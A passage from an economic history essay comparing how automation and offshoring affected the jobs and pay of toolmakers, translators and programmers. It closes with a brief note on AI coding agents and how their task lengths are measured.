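American toolmakers were therefore hurt mainly by job losses. Their hourly pay also fell by about a sixth after inflation, far less than handloom weavers' earnings did. Toolmakers who kept their jobs still earned more than most workers. Earnings may have fallen by far more than a sixth for those who lost their jobs, but neither survey follows people after they leave the trade.

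Status is harder to judge. Toolmakers have kept more control over their work than many machinists did, since they often learn both to program computer-controlled machines and to run them. Their formal training seems to have become less common. According to *Tool and Die Makers*, a US government careers guide from around 2004, most toolmakers trained for four or five years in apprenticeships or college programmes, and employers typically recommended an apprenticeship. The Bureau's current guide, which also covers machinists, describes on-the-job training as typical and mentions that "some" new workers enter apprenticeships. This change of wording is weak evidence, but it is consistent with an industry that had lost half its jobs and in which few shops planned to grow.

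### Pattern makers

Pattern making shrank even more. The Bureau's employer survey covers metal and plastic pattern makers in 2004, 2011 and 2023, and wood pattern makers in 2004, 2011 and 2020.

| Year | Metal and plastic: jobs | Hourly pay | Wood: jobs | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7,010 | $18.06 | 2,070 | $14.44 |
| 2011 | 4,290 | $19.21 | 820 | $18.69 |
| 2020 | – | – | 190 | $31.31 |
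| 2023 | 2,150 | $23.88 | – | – |

Metal and plastic pattern makers lost more than two thirds of their jobs in nineteen years. In 2004 they earned 29 percent more than the typical American worker. By May 2025 that premium had fallen to 14 percent, with median pay of $58,000 a year, according to WageDex, a website that compiles the Bureau's data. Toolmakers, who shared many customers and machines with pattern makers, also lost about half of their premium.

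By 2004, the pay premium of wood pattern makers had shrunk to 3 percent over the typical worker. Their numbers then fell to only 190 by 2020. Their median pay appears to have more than doubled over the same period. Another of the Bureau's estimates, for 260 wood pattern makers, puts the median at $23.38. The increase is a poor guide to how people in the trade fared, because the median in such a small occupation can rise simply when lower-paid members leave. Those who remained may have been the most experienced or may have worked for the best-paying foundries.

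### Shortages without higher pay

While the trade was shrinking, employers complained that they couldn't find enough toolmakers. Canis reported in 2012 that the average toolmaker was 52 years old and that managers could not find replacements with enough training in mathematics and technology.

Allegheny College's *Trends in the Tooling and Machining Industry of Crawford County* (2019) found the same complaint in a part of Pennsylvania with many tool shops. Most of the 28 shops surveyed had increased their sales over the previous five years, by about 23 percent on average. Yet their employment fell by 18 percent between 2008 and 2018, which the study attributes to difficulty finding workers, since demand for toolmakers had not fallen. The 18 percent figure excludes one firm that had a large effect on the county's total, so it does not describe the local labour market as a whole. Rising sales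 with fewer workers could also mean that new machines had made some workers unnecessary.

The Bureau expects the combined employment of machinists and toolmakers to fall slightly between 2025 and 2035, but it still expects about 30,400 openings a year, all from people who retire or change occupation. For toolmakers alone, it projects a 9 percent fall in employment, which it attributes to further automation.

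Tool shops can't fill such vacancies quickly, because a toolmaker takes about five years to train. Small shops have particular reason to hesitate to take on an apprentice, because they pay for his classes and for the time of the experienced people who teach him, and a larger employer may then hire him away. In May 2025 the median toolmaker in transportation equipment, which includes cars and aircraft, earned $78,200, compared with $63,160 in fabricated metal products. During the long slump, shops that were laying people off also had little use for apprentices. Many of the people they didn't train then would have been experienced toolmakers by the time the older generation retired.

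The shortage of toolmakers has so far not pushed their pay back up, though by Adam Smith's reasoning it should. Their median pay rose by 18.8 percent between May 2019 and May 2025, according to WageDex, while the median occupation's rose by 24.5 percent. Prices rose by about 26 percent, so toolmakers' real pay fell by around 6 percent.

The most likely reason is that their employers can't charge much more. If an American shop raises its quote, a car maker can order the die from abroad, and the shops have little profit to give up. Among the firms that answered the Trade Commission's questionnaire, operating income in 2001 was less than 1 percent of sales. Marshall's plasterers could raise their pay because builders had no good substitute for them, but tool shops can buy another computer-controlled machine or give the simpler work to a machinist, whose median pay is about $5,000 a year lower.

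In this industry, a shortage means that shops can't find enough people at the wage they are willing or able to pay. Retirement may also hide some pay rises, because the median wage can fall when a trainee replaces a 64-year-old on top pay, even if the shop has given everyone a rise.

Young people who are good with machines can also choose other work, such as repairing industrial machinery. Toolmakers earned 15 percent more than these repairers in 1983 and 11 percent more in 2002, but by May 2025 the medians were almost equal, at $64,050 for toolmakers and $64,100 for industrial machinery mechanics and related maintenance workers. The Bureau has changed its categories since 1983, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but this comparison is probably fairer than the one with all workers because both groups need mechanical skill and depend on factories. However, unlike dies, which can come from anywhere,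 broken machines have to be repaired on site.

The careers guide of around 2004 forecast "excellent opportunities and very high earnings" for people with the right skills. The number of toolmakers has since fallen by 43 percent. A good apprentice may still have found a job easily, because so many older toolmakers were retiring, but the shortage did little to stop real pay from falling.

### Comparison with software work

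In toolmaking, new technology raised American productivity and also helped less experienced foreign shops compete. AI could do the same for software if it lets cheaper, less experienced programmers produce work that once required expensive ones. Software is also easier to send abroad than a steel die, and programmers in many countries can start using a new AI tool within days of each other.

Automation can also reduce the savings from low wages abroad. In the earlier example, a Chinese shop saved 37 percent when labour made up 40 percent of the cost of a die. If machines reduced labour to 10 percent of the cost, the same wage gap would save only 9 percent. If AI reduced the labour needed for software in the same way, companies might have less reason to move work abroad, but only because they would need fewer programmers in any country.

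Toolmakers' experience with apprenticeships suggests that if software companies stop hiring beginners, there may be a shortage of experienced people many years later. Judging by the toolmakers' figures, such a shortage may not raise pay. The supply of programmers could recover faster, though, because a toolmaker has to spend years in a shop with expensive equipment and a teacher, while people can learn much of programming at university or on their own computers.

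The largest difference between toolmakers and programmers is probably demand. Toolmakers' work depended on how many new products manufacturers launched, and cheaper dies did little to increase that number. Companies have many more possible uses for software, including programs they would never have ordered at the old price. Programmers also work for banks, hospitals, shops and governments, while American tool shops relied on car makers for about half of their orders. This variety protects programmers if one industry declines or moves abroad, but it protects them much less against AI, which can change how they work in all of those industries at once.

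## Translators and machine translation

Translators work with written text, and interpreters with speech or sign language. In the United States, both usually need a bachelor's degree and fluency in at least two languages, but most don't need a certificate, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. The skill takes years to acquire, but few rules limit who can offer to translate.

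Translators encountered software that could do part of their job earlier than most office workers did. Google launched Google Translate in 2006 and a mobile app in 2010. In 2016 and 2017 it moved the service to neural networks, which produced much better translations. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. By 2026 Google Translate was handling about a trillion words a month (Colliander, 2026, *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*).

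### From translating to post-editing

In post-editing, software writes a draft and a person checks it against the original and corrects it. Much of this work comes to freelance translators through agencies. They usually pay by the word, or by the minute of video for subtitles, and they pay less for post-editing because they expect it to go faster. A translator of television subtitles from English into Czech told the Financial Times (*How AI has de-skilled translation*) that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing.

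Hourly pay depends on the rate and on how much a translator finishes in an hour. Suppose that translating one minute of video from scratch takes ten minutes of work (an assumption, since the article gives only the rates). At $5 the translator earns $30 an hour. At $1.50, hourly pay depends on how much time the machine's draft saves:

| Work per minute of video | Hourly pay at $1.50 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes (no time saved) | $9 |
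| 5 minutes | $18 |
| 3 minutes | $30 |
| 2 minutes | $45 |

The Czech translator would have to work more than three times as fast to keep the same hourly pay. Smaller cuts are easier to offset by working faster. In 2023 Arle Lommel, an analyst at the market research firm CSA, estimated that post-editing cost customers about 60 percent as much as ordinary translation, according to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*. If rates fall in the same proportion, a translator who works twice as fast earns 20 percent more an hour.

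Lommel expected translators to gain enough speed, but many of them disagree. A translator in Taiwan told the Financial Times that thorough post-editing is two or three times harder than translating, because he has to examine both texts at once. Better software doesn't entirely solve this. Experts cited by Colliander warn that the more natural a machine translation sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter. Translators' speed therefore depends partly on how many missed errors they are willing to accept.

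Payment by the word also leaves the translator with the risk of a bad draft, which takes longer to fix but pays the same. Girletti and Lefer (2025) questioned 176 Belgian freelancers in 2024 for *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction*. Those who did post-editing overwhelmingly preferred to charge by the hour, but agencies mostly paid by the word. Only 21 percent were satisfied with what they earned from post-editing for agencies, the lowest satisfaction rate in the survey. About half of the freelancers did not offer post-editing.

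*Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview study, compares post-editing to sewing one seam instead of making the whole garment. The Financial Times argues that software took over the hardest part of the job, working out how to convey a meaning in another language, and left the routine part. Translators would then resemble Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks, whose wages fell after computers took over their harder tasks. The comparison with the clerks fits cheap post-editing better than careful post-editing, since finding a subtle mistake takes someone who could have translated the text. But many buyers don't pay for that care. Experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse post-editing work and that less skilled people replace them.

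Some buyers also no longer have a person check machine translations. In China, companies now deliver nearly 30 percent of translation tasks by machine alone and about 40 percent by machine with human post-editing, according to industry figures reported in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026).

### Jobs that never appeared

Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two Oxford researchers, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after the Google Translate app came out in 2010. They used local search interest in Google Translate to measure its use, and found that translator employment did worse where use was higher. *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a summary of their 2025 study by the note-taking service Coconote, gives the main estimate that a 1 percent rise in use lowered the growth of translator employment by 0.7 percentage points. Frey, in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language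 Skills*, puts the total at about 28,000 fewer jobs between 2010 and 2023. Most of these were jobs that employers never created, so few people would have noticed a loss. Demand for workers who speak a foreign language also grew more slowly in other occupations.

Places where people search for Google Translate may differ in other ways that affect translators. The researchers dealt with this in part by using an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect translators' jobs only through the use of machine translation. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none.

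The translation software company wxrks objects that ordinary people search for Google Translate, while most paid work comes from large companies with long-term contracts. This criticism of the measure is fair, but if searches were unrelated to how businesses behave, the study would probably have found no effect. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of the estimate than on its direction. The national total of 28,000 is less certain than the local comparison because work can move within the country. If a company in Ohio replaces a local translator with an agency in New York, the job leaves Ohio but isn't lost nationally.

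### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Changes appear faster on online platforms, because clients hire for one job at a time. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) compared translators on a large freelance platform with similar freelancers in construction design, a field that ChatGPT had barely affected. The study covered the six months before ChatGPT's release and ten months from January 2023. Relative to the designers, the number of translation jobs that translators accepted fell 9.0 percent, and their earnings from those jobs fell 29.7 percent.

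The 29.7 percent estimate is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how the researchers treated months without work. Translators in the full sample had no translation job in about four months out of five, and the study uses the logarithm of earnings, which is undefined for zero. The evidence that there was a loss is stronger, since the loss also appeared when the researchers allowed each market its own trend and used a different method to choose the comparison group.

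Web developers on the same platform gained work over the same period. Qiao and colleagues explain the difference by proposing a threshold. Improvements in AI help freelancers by saving them time until the AI is good enough for clients to use instead of a freelancer, after which further improvements hurt them. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, some kinds of freelance work went from gaining to losing, and none went the other way. One new model is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result suggests that early gains from AI can reverse.

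*AI-Driven Labor Substitution* found that Google's neural translation system reduced the number of human translations sold on a large online market in 2016 and 2017, years before ChatGPT. The decline was much larger after ChatGPT. The number of new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half within two years, according to Oxford Internet Institute figures cited in the Financial Times.

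### Employment held up for years

For a long time, official figures gave little sign of a crisis. Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024) reports that the number of American translators and interpreters rose by 49.4 percent between 2008 and 2018, and attributes this largely to globalisation. Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) summarises an OECD study of ten countries, which found that translation apps did not reduce job advertisements for language professionals from 2015 to 2019.

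Lower prices probably helped because demand was elastic. Organisations leave most of their documents untranslated, so they ordered more translation when post-editing made it cheaper. CSA estimated that worldwide revenue from language services grew by 23 percent after inflation between 2012 and 2022.

The American figures below come from the Bureau's surveys and guides, some as reported by Understanding AI, WageDex and the language-industry news site Slator. The pay figures exclude the self-employed, and the last column compares pay with the median for all occupations.

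| Year | All jobs | Employees only | Median pay | Pay premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | – | 18,600 | $32,590 | – |
| 2010–11 | 58,400 | 47,950 | $44,160 | – |
| 2016 | 68,200 | – | $46,120 | 25% |
| 2023 | 78,300 | 51,560 | $57,090 | 19% |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 52,060 | $60,170 | 18% |

The number of employees more than doubled between 2002 and 2011, then grew by only 9 percent over the next fourteen years. Total jobs, including self-employment, fell by 4,400 between 2023 and 2025. Almost all of the loss seems to have been among the self-employed, who held about 25,000 jobs (32 percent) in 2023 and about 21,000 (28 percent) in 2025. Freelancers have no contract that protects them when a client tries machine translation, so it makes sense that they lost work first, although a two-year change in a small occupation could partly be statistical noise.

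These employment figures also combine translators with interpreters. Schools, hospitals and courts employ many interpreters, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for sign language interpreting in video calls to grow. Interpreting could have grown while written translation shrank, without the total showing the decline. The figures are therefore weak evidence that translators were safe.

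Pay fell well before the number of jobs did. Between 2010 and 2021, employment rose by 19 percent while median pay fell by 8 percent after inflation. Pay partly recovered in 2022, but over the six years to May 2025 it rose by only 16.1 percent, according to WageDex, while prices rose by about 26 percent. Translators and interpreters therefore lost about 8 percent of their real pay, slightly more than toolmakers did in the same years. The Financial Times reports that their typical pay is now below the average for the whole economy. This is consistent with the premium in the table, because very high earners raise the average but not the median.

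Freelancers' incomes are harder to measure, and most of the evidence comes from surveys, which unhappy translators may have been more likely to answer. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) summarises the main European ones. In the 2024 European Language Industry Survey, freelancers reported an overall fall in both prices and work for the first time. A year later, 23 percent were considering leaving the profession and 57 percent said they earned enough from it. But in another 2024 survey, by the European Language Council, about 70 percent of the 600 respondents said their rates had risen or stayed the same. A stable rate still loses value to inflation, and translators paid the same rate earn less if they have less work.

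### Which translators kept their rates?

Translators' pay varies widely, which averages hide. Even before ChatGPT, pay was becoming more unequal while the industry grew, according to *Is automation changing the translation profession?* (Pym and Torres-Simón, 2021).

American court interpreters are among the best protected. Most states require them to be certified, and civil rights law obliges courts to provide language services. Slator reports that court interpreters in several states went on strike in 2023 and that some won raises. They are in a similar position to Marshall's plasterers, because an interpreter's pay is a small part of the cost of a trial and the court may have no legal substitute.

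Legal translators have several kinds of protection from machine translation. Barbara Leon, a freelancer in Spain, told Understanding AI that the English legal term "trust" has 20 or 30 possible Spanish translations, and that choosing one requires knowledge of both countries' laws. A mistake in a contract can also be very expensive, and some courts and government agencies accept only documents that an expert human translator has signed.

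Knowledge of the subject did not always protect translators. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, told the Financial Times that agencies in her field cut their rates per word by about half when they introduced post-editing. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* also found that neural translation replaced more human work on analytical texts than on cultural or emotional ones. Contracts are presumably closer to analytical texts, so legal translators should have been among the first to lose work if only the difficulty of the text mattered. Liability and the signature rule probably explain much of why some were not.

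The language-learning company Duolingo applied the same reasoning. In 2024 it used machines for much of its lesson content and had people check the results, but it used human translators for every button in its app, even those with text as simple as "quit". Luis von Ahn, the chief executive, told Michigan Public that the company could not risk a mistake there.

虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) describes a Chinese translation company that now specialises in medical work, where a mistake can injure someone. Its founder charged 3,500 yuan for a day of interpreting in 2017 and can now charge up to 8,000 at the top of the market, though the two prices may not be for equally demanding work. Meanwhile, rates for written translation fell from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less. Interpreters have lost work too. Automatic subtitles have replaced them at many small and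 medium-sized events, and interpreting orders are down by at least 20 percent.

Literary translators earned less than business translators and subtitlers in a Finnish study that Girletti and Lefer describe, but they rated their own status highly whether or not they were satisfied with their income. Publishers still want human translators for books, but that has not guaranteed translators enough work. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' association, surveyed its members and other authors. More than a third of the translators who replied had lost work to generative AI, according to *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026).

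Subtitlers and translators of routine commercial text have had the least protection. Their buyers can often tolerate small errors, and the agencies that hire them set their rates. Even before ChatGPT, a 2022 survey of 1,966 film and television translators across Europe by Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas found only a limited correlation between experience and income.

Clients' trust seems to help translators earn more. According to Girletti and Lefer, surveys in several countries have found that translators charge more when they work directly for a client than through an agency. Better translators may be the ones who find direct clients, so the difference in rates does not prove that the relationship itself raises them. Many freelancers would like more direct clients, but few have managed to get them.

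The evidence conflicts on whether experience protects a translator. After ChatGPT's release, experienced translators were more likely than newer ones to leave the platform that Qiao and colleagues studied, perhaps because they had better alternatives or refused to work at the new rates. In China, 虎嗅网 says beginners are being shut out, because clients choose people with years of experience and the cheap jobs on which newcomers used to learn now go to machines or pay almost nothing. In the European survey, the share of translators with less than two years' experience who saw translation as a viable long-term career fell from 69 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025.

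## Programmers before generative AI

Programmers have been automating parts of their own work since the early 1950s. Some of them predicted at the time that a machine would replace one kind of worker, the coder. In the 1970s, critics argued that managers were turning programming as a whole into routine work. The number of Americans who write software still kept growing, although one official category, "computer programmers", shrank sharply after 2000.

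### Planners and coders

Between 1947 and 1949, the mathematicians Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann wrote three reports on how to prepare computer programs, which were the main textbooks until the early 1950s. Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process* describes the division of labour the reports assumed. A planner, usually a male scientist, would put the problem into mathematical form, choose a method of calculation, check its precision, scale the numbers to fit the machine and work out how the program would run. A coder would then write out each step in a form the machine could read. On ENIAC, an early electronic computer for the US military, nearly all the coders were women.

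The army already organised hand calculation in this way. According to *The Myth of the Coder* (Bullynck and De Mol, 2024), mathematicians prepared sheets that set out every step, and human "computers" followed them. *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) reports that nearly two hundred young women did such work during the war and that six of them became ENIAC's programmers.

Coding was harder than the planners had expected. ENIAC's coders often had to rework the plan before they could finish the code. They also had to tell programming mistakes from hardware faults, so they learned the machine in detail. Some scientists eventually left the whole job to them.

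Few employers ever had separate coders. "Coder" was mostly a name for the part of a programmer's work that a computer could take over. When someone at a 1954 summer conference at MIT asked who distinguished between coders and programmers, only 8 of more than 50 participants said they did, and only Douglas Aircraft kept the two strictly apart. Bullynck and De Mol attribute the popular image of the coder largely to Grace Hopper, who ran the automatic programming department at the computer maker UNIVAC. Three articles by Hopper and her team contain 60 percent of the mentions of human coders that Bullynck and De Mol found in two trade magazines between 1954 and 1960. Hopper was promoting software that would do the coder's job, and she conceded that nobody had ever clearly distinguished coders from programmers.

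### What FORTRAN automated

John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project at IBM, recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that programming and debugging could make up three quarters of the cost of running a computer centre in 1954. A centre usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and finding errors used a quarter to a half of the machine's time.

In 1957, IBM released FORTRAN, a programming language with a compiler, a program that translates statements people can read into machine instructions. A programmer could write the formula for solving a quadratic equation on one line, much as it appears in a textbook. The compiler worked out the order of the arithmetic, wrote the instructions for repeating a calculation for each number in a list, and removed duplicate steps.

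*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) describes an early job by a programmer who had taken a one-day course. He wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but he corrected a mistake in one statement and got the right answer. He thought that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. Backus and his colleagues chose this example themselves, but Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported similar savings in wider use. He estimated that FORTRAN had cut the cost of programming and debugging to about a quarter and was producing over half of the new instructions at some sixty computer centres.

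People at the time called this "automatic programming" because programming had largely meant writing instructions in the machine's code, and the computer now generated those instructions. They also used the term for much simpler aids, such as software that let programmers type short abbreviations instead of numerical codes.

Many programmers doubted that FORTRAN could work. Earlier systems had made computers run five or ten times slower, and some promoters had claimed that these systems had almost human abilities. Backus (1976), in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, also blamed pride. He wrote that programmers saw themselves as a "priesthood" with skills too complex for ordinary people. By his account, they welcomed help with clerical drudgery but scorned any plan to open programming to more people. FORTRAN won them over because its programs ran almost as fast as handwritten ones.

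### High pay without an entry barrier

Programmers' priestly reputation was new. A review in *Essays in History* of Nathan Ensmenger's history of programming, *The Computer Boys Take Over*, summarises how the occupation gained status. Early computers were so awkward that using them well took ingenuity, and by the 1950s many people saw programming as a "black art" that depended on individual ability. As its prestige grew, observers began to describe it as masculine work. Most new recruits were men, and they soon far outnumbered the women who had started as coders.

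Demand grew even faster than the number of recruits. By 1967 the United States had about 100,000 programmers, and according to an industry study, employers needed at least 50,000 more immediately. *Fortune* reported that year that programming was probably the country's highest-paid technological occupation. Some New York firms sent programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison and promised them jobs on release. Women shared in the boom to some extent. Ensmenger's *Making Programming Masculine* quotes a 1967 *Cosmopolitan* article that said a talented "computer girl" could earn as much as $20,000 a year.

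Unlike the compositors, programmers never controlled who entered their trade. In the 1960s several organisations tried to introduce certificates, but nobody could agree on what made a good programmer. IBM's aptitude test, which many employers used, predicted little, and a review of research found that a mathematics degree made no significant difference. A programmer with a doctorate might work as an equal beside one who had stopped at high school. Requiring a degree would have shut out thousands of experienced people.

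Programmers' bargaining power therefore came from scarcity, and they used it by changing jobs. About a quarter of them left their employer each year. They were less successful at rising within a company, because employers promoted "systems analysts", who decided what a program should do, and often treated programming as a dead end. Ensmenger and Aspray report that many programmers in the 1960s worried about burning out by forty.

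### Kraft's prediction

Managers disliked depending on such people. At a 1968 NATO conference on "software engineering", one speaker compared programmers to crofters (small tenant farmers) and hardware makers to industrialists. Others called for mass production of software. Companies also advertised tools that would supposedly make skilled programmers unnecessary. General Electric said its G-WIZ compiler would let managers write their own programs, and IBM promoted its PL/1 language with "Susie Meyers", a young woman in a miniskirt who had no programming experience.

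In *Programmers and Managers* (1977), the sociologist Philip Kraft applied Braverman's theory to software and argued that employers were splitting programming into simple tasks for lower-paid workers. He considered structured programming central to this effort. This method limits programmers to a few standard ways of arranging instructions, such as repeating a step or choosing between two, so that others can follow the program more easily. Kraft compared it to a conveyor belt. He saw the same purpose in ready-made modules, which reduced the amount of new code, and in "chief programmer teams", in which one senior person directed the rest.

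Three years earlier, in *Pushing Professionalism* (1974), Kraft had been more cautious, writing that managers had succeeded only partially at best. Programming was hard to learn, it had few fixed rules that a supervisor could enforce, and most managers could not tell a good program from a bad one. He thought employers were therefore trying a ladder of job titles instead, which looked like a professional career but left employers in charge of standards and promotion.

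The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of structured programming, dismissed the book in *A book review* (1978). He complained that Kraft gave almost no evidence, and said he had never met a manager foolish enough to replace experienced programmers with cheap beginners when competence was so scarce. He thought programming required more intellectual skill than before, because machines had taken over the clerical part and left the difficult part, while customers wanted more ambitious software.

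Dijkstra was right about how programmers' skill would change. Kraft had expected programming to become more fragmented and less skilled, and maintenance, the work of correcting and updating existing programs, to be especially easy for managers to control. Robert Glass, a programmer who reviewed these predictions almost three decades later in *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, found that both had failed. Software had become more complex, and maintenance was no easier to control. Glass adds that newer methods had largely replaced structured programming. It would be fairer to say that programmers absorbed it, since its standard patterns are part of nearly every modern language. Learning those patterns did not make programmers unskilled.

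Pay data support the same conclusion. In 1983, six years after Kraft's book, the median full-time programmer earned 53 percent more than the median full-time worker, according to figures Mellor published. Toolmakers earned a smaller premium.

Kraft's predictions about control were more accurate. Backus, who had no known sympathy with Marxist sociology, observed in 1976 that programmers now worked under pressure from superiors who knew how long a program should take. As Kraft had foreseen, programmers never gained a physician's power to license newcomers. Trade unions have played almost no part in the industry. Job titles did multiply, but employers who wanted interchangeable programmers failed for decades to get them. Ensmenger and Aspray think Kraft's main error was to treat what managers wrote about their methods as a description of what happened at work.

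### The dot-com bust and offshoring

A harder period began in 2000, when internet companies started to fail in large numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the number of full-time computer programmers from its household survey:

| Year | Full-time programmers | Change since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 | – |
| 2003 | 492,000 | down 29% |
| 2006 | 540,000 | down 22% |
| 2011 | 411,000 | down 40% |
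| 2015 | 450,000 | down 35% |
| 2019 | 425,000 | down 38% |
| 2022 | 422,000 | down 39% |

Almost three quarters of the loss in programming jobs up to 2022 had occurred by 2003. Only about a quarter of those jobs had returned by 2006, and many Americans blamed offshoring. HeraldNet's *Flight of jobs abroad on rise* reported that Indian programmers earned about $10 an hour. A company could send them a specification and receive the finished code over the internet.

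In the best-known forecast, the research firm Forrester predicted in 2002 that 3.3 million American service jobs would move abroad by 2015. *Offshore Outsourcing* (Vaas, 2003) reported that 472,632 of them would be computer jobs, a more precise figure than any such forecast could justify. In 2004 Forrester raised the total to 3.4 million and the computer jobs to 542,000 (Amble, 2004, *US jobs exodus accelerating*).

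Offshoring cannot explain most of the early losses. The number of full-time programmers fell by 197,000 between 2000 and 2003. Forrester, which did not play down offshoring, expected only 181,000 computer-related jobs of every kind to have moved abroad by the end of 2005. The failure of internet companies must have caused much of the decline. Offshoring may have mattered more afterwards, by taking work that would otherwise have returned.

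The large net job loss that people feared from Forrester's forecast did not happen. Between 2003 and 2015 the number of full-time programmers fell by 42,000, but employers were hiring many more software developers. This does not prove Forrester wrong, because it predicted how many jobs would move abroad, not how many would remain, and a company can send one project to India while hiring Americans for another. But anyone who read the forecast in 2003 as a reason to avoid a career in software drew the wrong conclusion.

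### Programmers or developers?

Official statistics separate programmers from developers, whom the Bureau used to call software engineers. According to Fortune (2025), programmers mostly write code, while developers also design the software and have wider duties. This division resembles the old one between coder and planner, and is about as blurred in practice. Still, Greenspun (2010) noted in *Job outlook for computer programmers* that the Bureau forecast a 3 percent fall in programmers' jobs between 2008 and 2018 while ranking software engineers among the fastest-growing occupations.

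In 2019 the United States had 1,469,200 software developers and testers, almost seven times the number of programmers, according to CodeGuru's *Occupational Outlook for Programmers and Developers*. In May 2022 developers were the largest computer occupation.

Some of the decline in the number of programmers is only a change of label. *How many programmers are there?*, a page on Ensmenger's Computer Boys website, attributes the fall after 2000 to new categories that the Bureau introduced that year. This explanation is probably too simple, because a change of definition in 2000 should have caused one sudden drop, but the number fell in each of the next three years, when software companies were closing. Employers may also have renamed jobs gradually, since "developer" and "engineer" sounded better to recruits.

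Comparing the two official counts shows the size of the labelling problem. CodeGuru's ratio implies a little over 210,000 programmers in 2019, but the household survey found 425,000 working full time. At least 200,000 people were therefore counted as programmers in the household survey and as something else, most likely developers, in the other source. That is about three quarters of the decline since 2000. The bust did destroy jobs, but nobody can say with any confidence how much of the later decline came from lost jobs rather than relabelling.

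The number of developers is much harder to explain by relabelling. Even if all 264,000 programmers who disappeared from the household survey between 2000 and 2019 had become developers, they would have made up only 18 percent of the developers and testers in 2019. Programmers, developers and testers together numbered about 1.7 million that year, compared with 100,000 programmers in 1967.

Developers also earn more. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, the median programmer earned $98,670 in 2024 and the median developer or tester earned $131,450, a third more. Job titles probably account for part of this gap too. If employers give the best-paid programmers a new title, the median for the remaining programmers falls even though nobody's pay has changed. In May 2022 developers earned an average of $132,930, more than twice the $61,900 average for all occupations,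 according to the Bureau's *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023).

Fewer people work as programmers now, but unlike toolmakers, those who do are probably still paid about as well relative to other workers as they were forty years ago. Their median of $47.44 an hour in 2024 was nearly twice what the typical American worker earned a year later, compared with a premium of 53 percent in 1983. But the 2024 figure comes from the employer survey, which gave toolmakers a much larger premium than the household survey did, so most of the apparent gain probably comes from the change of survey.

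### Did better tools create the demand?

Compilers, modules and newer languages each made programmers more productive, and each time employers ended up hiring more of them. People who expect AI to be good for software jobs often cite this history and argue that the same will happen again.

Programming work did grow after the new tools arrived, but the tools were not the only cause. Computers were also becoming far cheaper, and businesses were buying them for accounts, payrolls and stock control. A rough calculation from Backus's figures shows why this mattered. Suppose that solving a problem in 1954 cost $100, of which $50 paid for programmers, $25 for machine time spent on debugging and $25 for running the finished program. FORTRAN cut the programming and debugging costs to a quarter, so the total fell to $43.75. Each problem now needed a quarter of the programmers' time, so customers had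 to order four times as many programs to keep the same number of programmers busy. For the lower price alone to produce that increase, the elasticity of demand would have to be about 1.7.

If machine time also becomes 90 percent cheaper, the total falls to about $15.60, and an elasticity of only 0.75 is enough. Cheaper hardware made it much easier for programming jobs to grow while tools improved. Some other falling cost might do the same for jobs under generative AI, but the history of compilers does not guarantee it.

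The argument also treats all software workers as one group. Demand grew for people who could design software, but the official category for people who mainly wrote code had lost two fifths of its full-time jobs by 2022. Even allowing for relabelling, growth in the occupation as a whole did not provide an income for a programmer who lost his job in 2002. Demand can also be satisfied, as it eventually was in Bessen's example of the cotton mills, though software buyers in 2022 showed no sign of having all they wanted.

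The earlier tools also did much less than their advertisements promised. Managers did not write their own programs with G-WIZ. Someone still had to find out what a customer needed, turn a vague request into exact rules, choose a method, divide a large system into parts that worked together, and work out why it failed. In 1965 the computer scientist Willis Ware wrote that no improvement in programming languages would shorten the thinking and analysis that programming requires. Programmers kept their jobs because the tools left them this work, so the precedent holds only if AI leaves it to them too.

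In *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, the economist Brad DeLong argues that coding agents, AI systems that write and change programs, continue the usual course of technological development. An agent produces a first draft from a description in ordinary language. A person then reviews, tests and corrects it, and remains responsible for what goes wrong. DeLong acknowledges that checking the result has become harder.

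The comparison with compilers is weakest when it comes to checking for mistakes. The FORTRAN programmer of 1957 looked for his mistake in the 47 statements he had written and could ignore the 1,000 instructions the compiler had produced from them. A developer who reviews an AI system's draft has to look for mistakes in code he did not write, much as a translator does when post-editing a machine translation.

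## Software jobs and pay since 2022

Since 2022, AI tools for programmers have gone from coding assistants, which suggest the next few lines of code as a person types, to coding agents, which work through whole tasks, including writing entire programs, largely on their own.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, to establish each task's length, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, more than three full working days for a person, on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about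 every 3.6 months.

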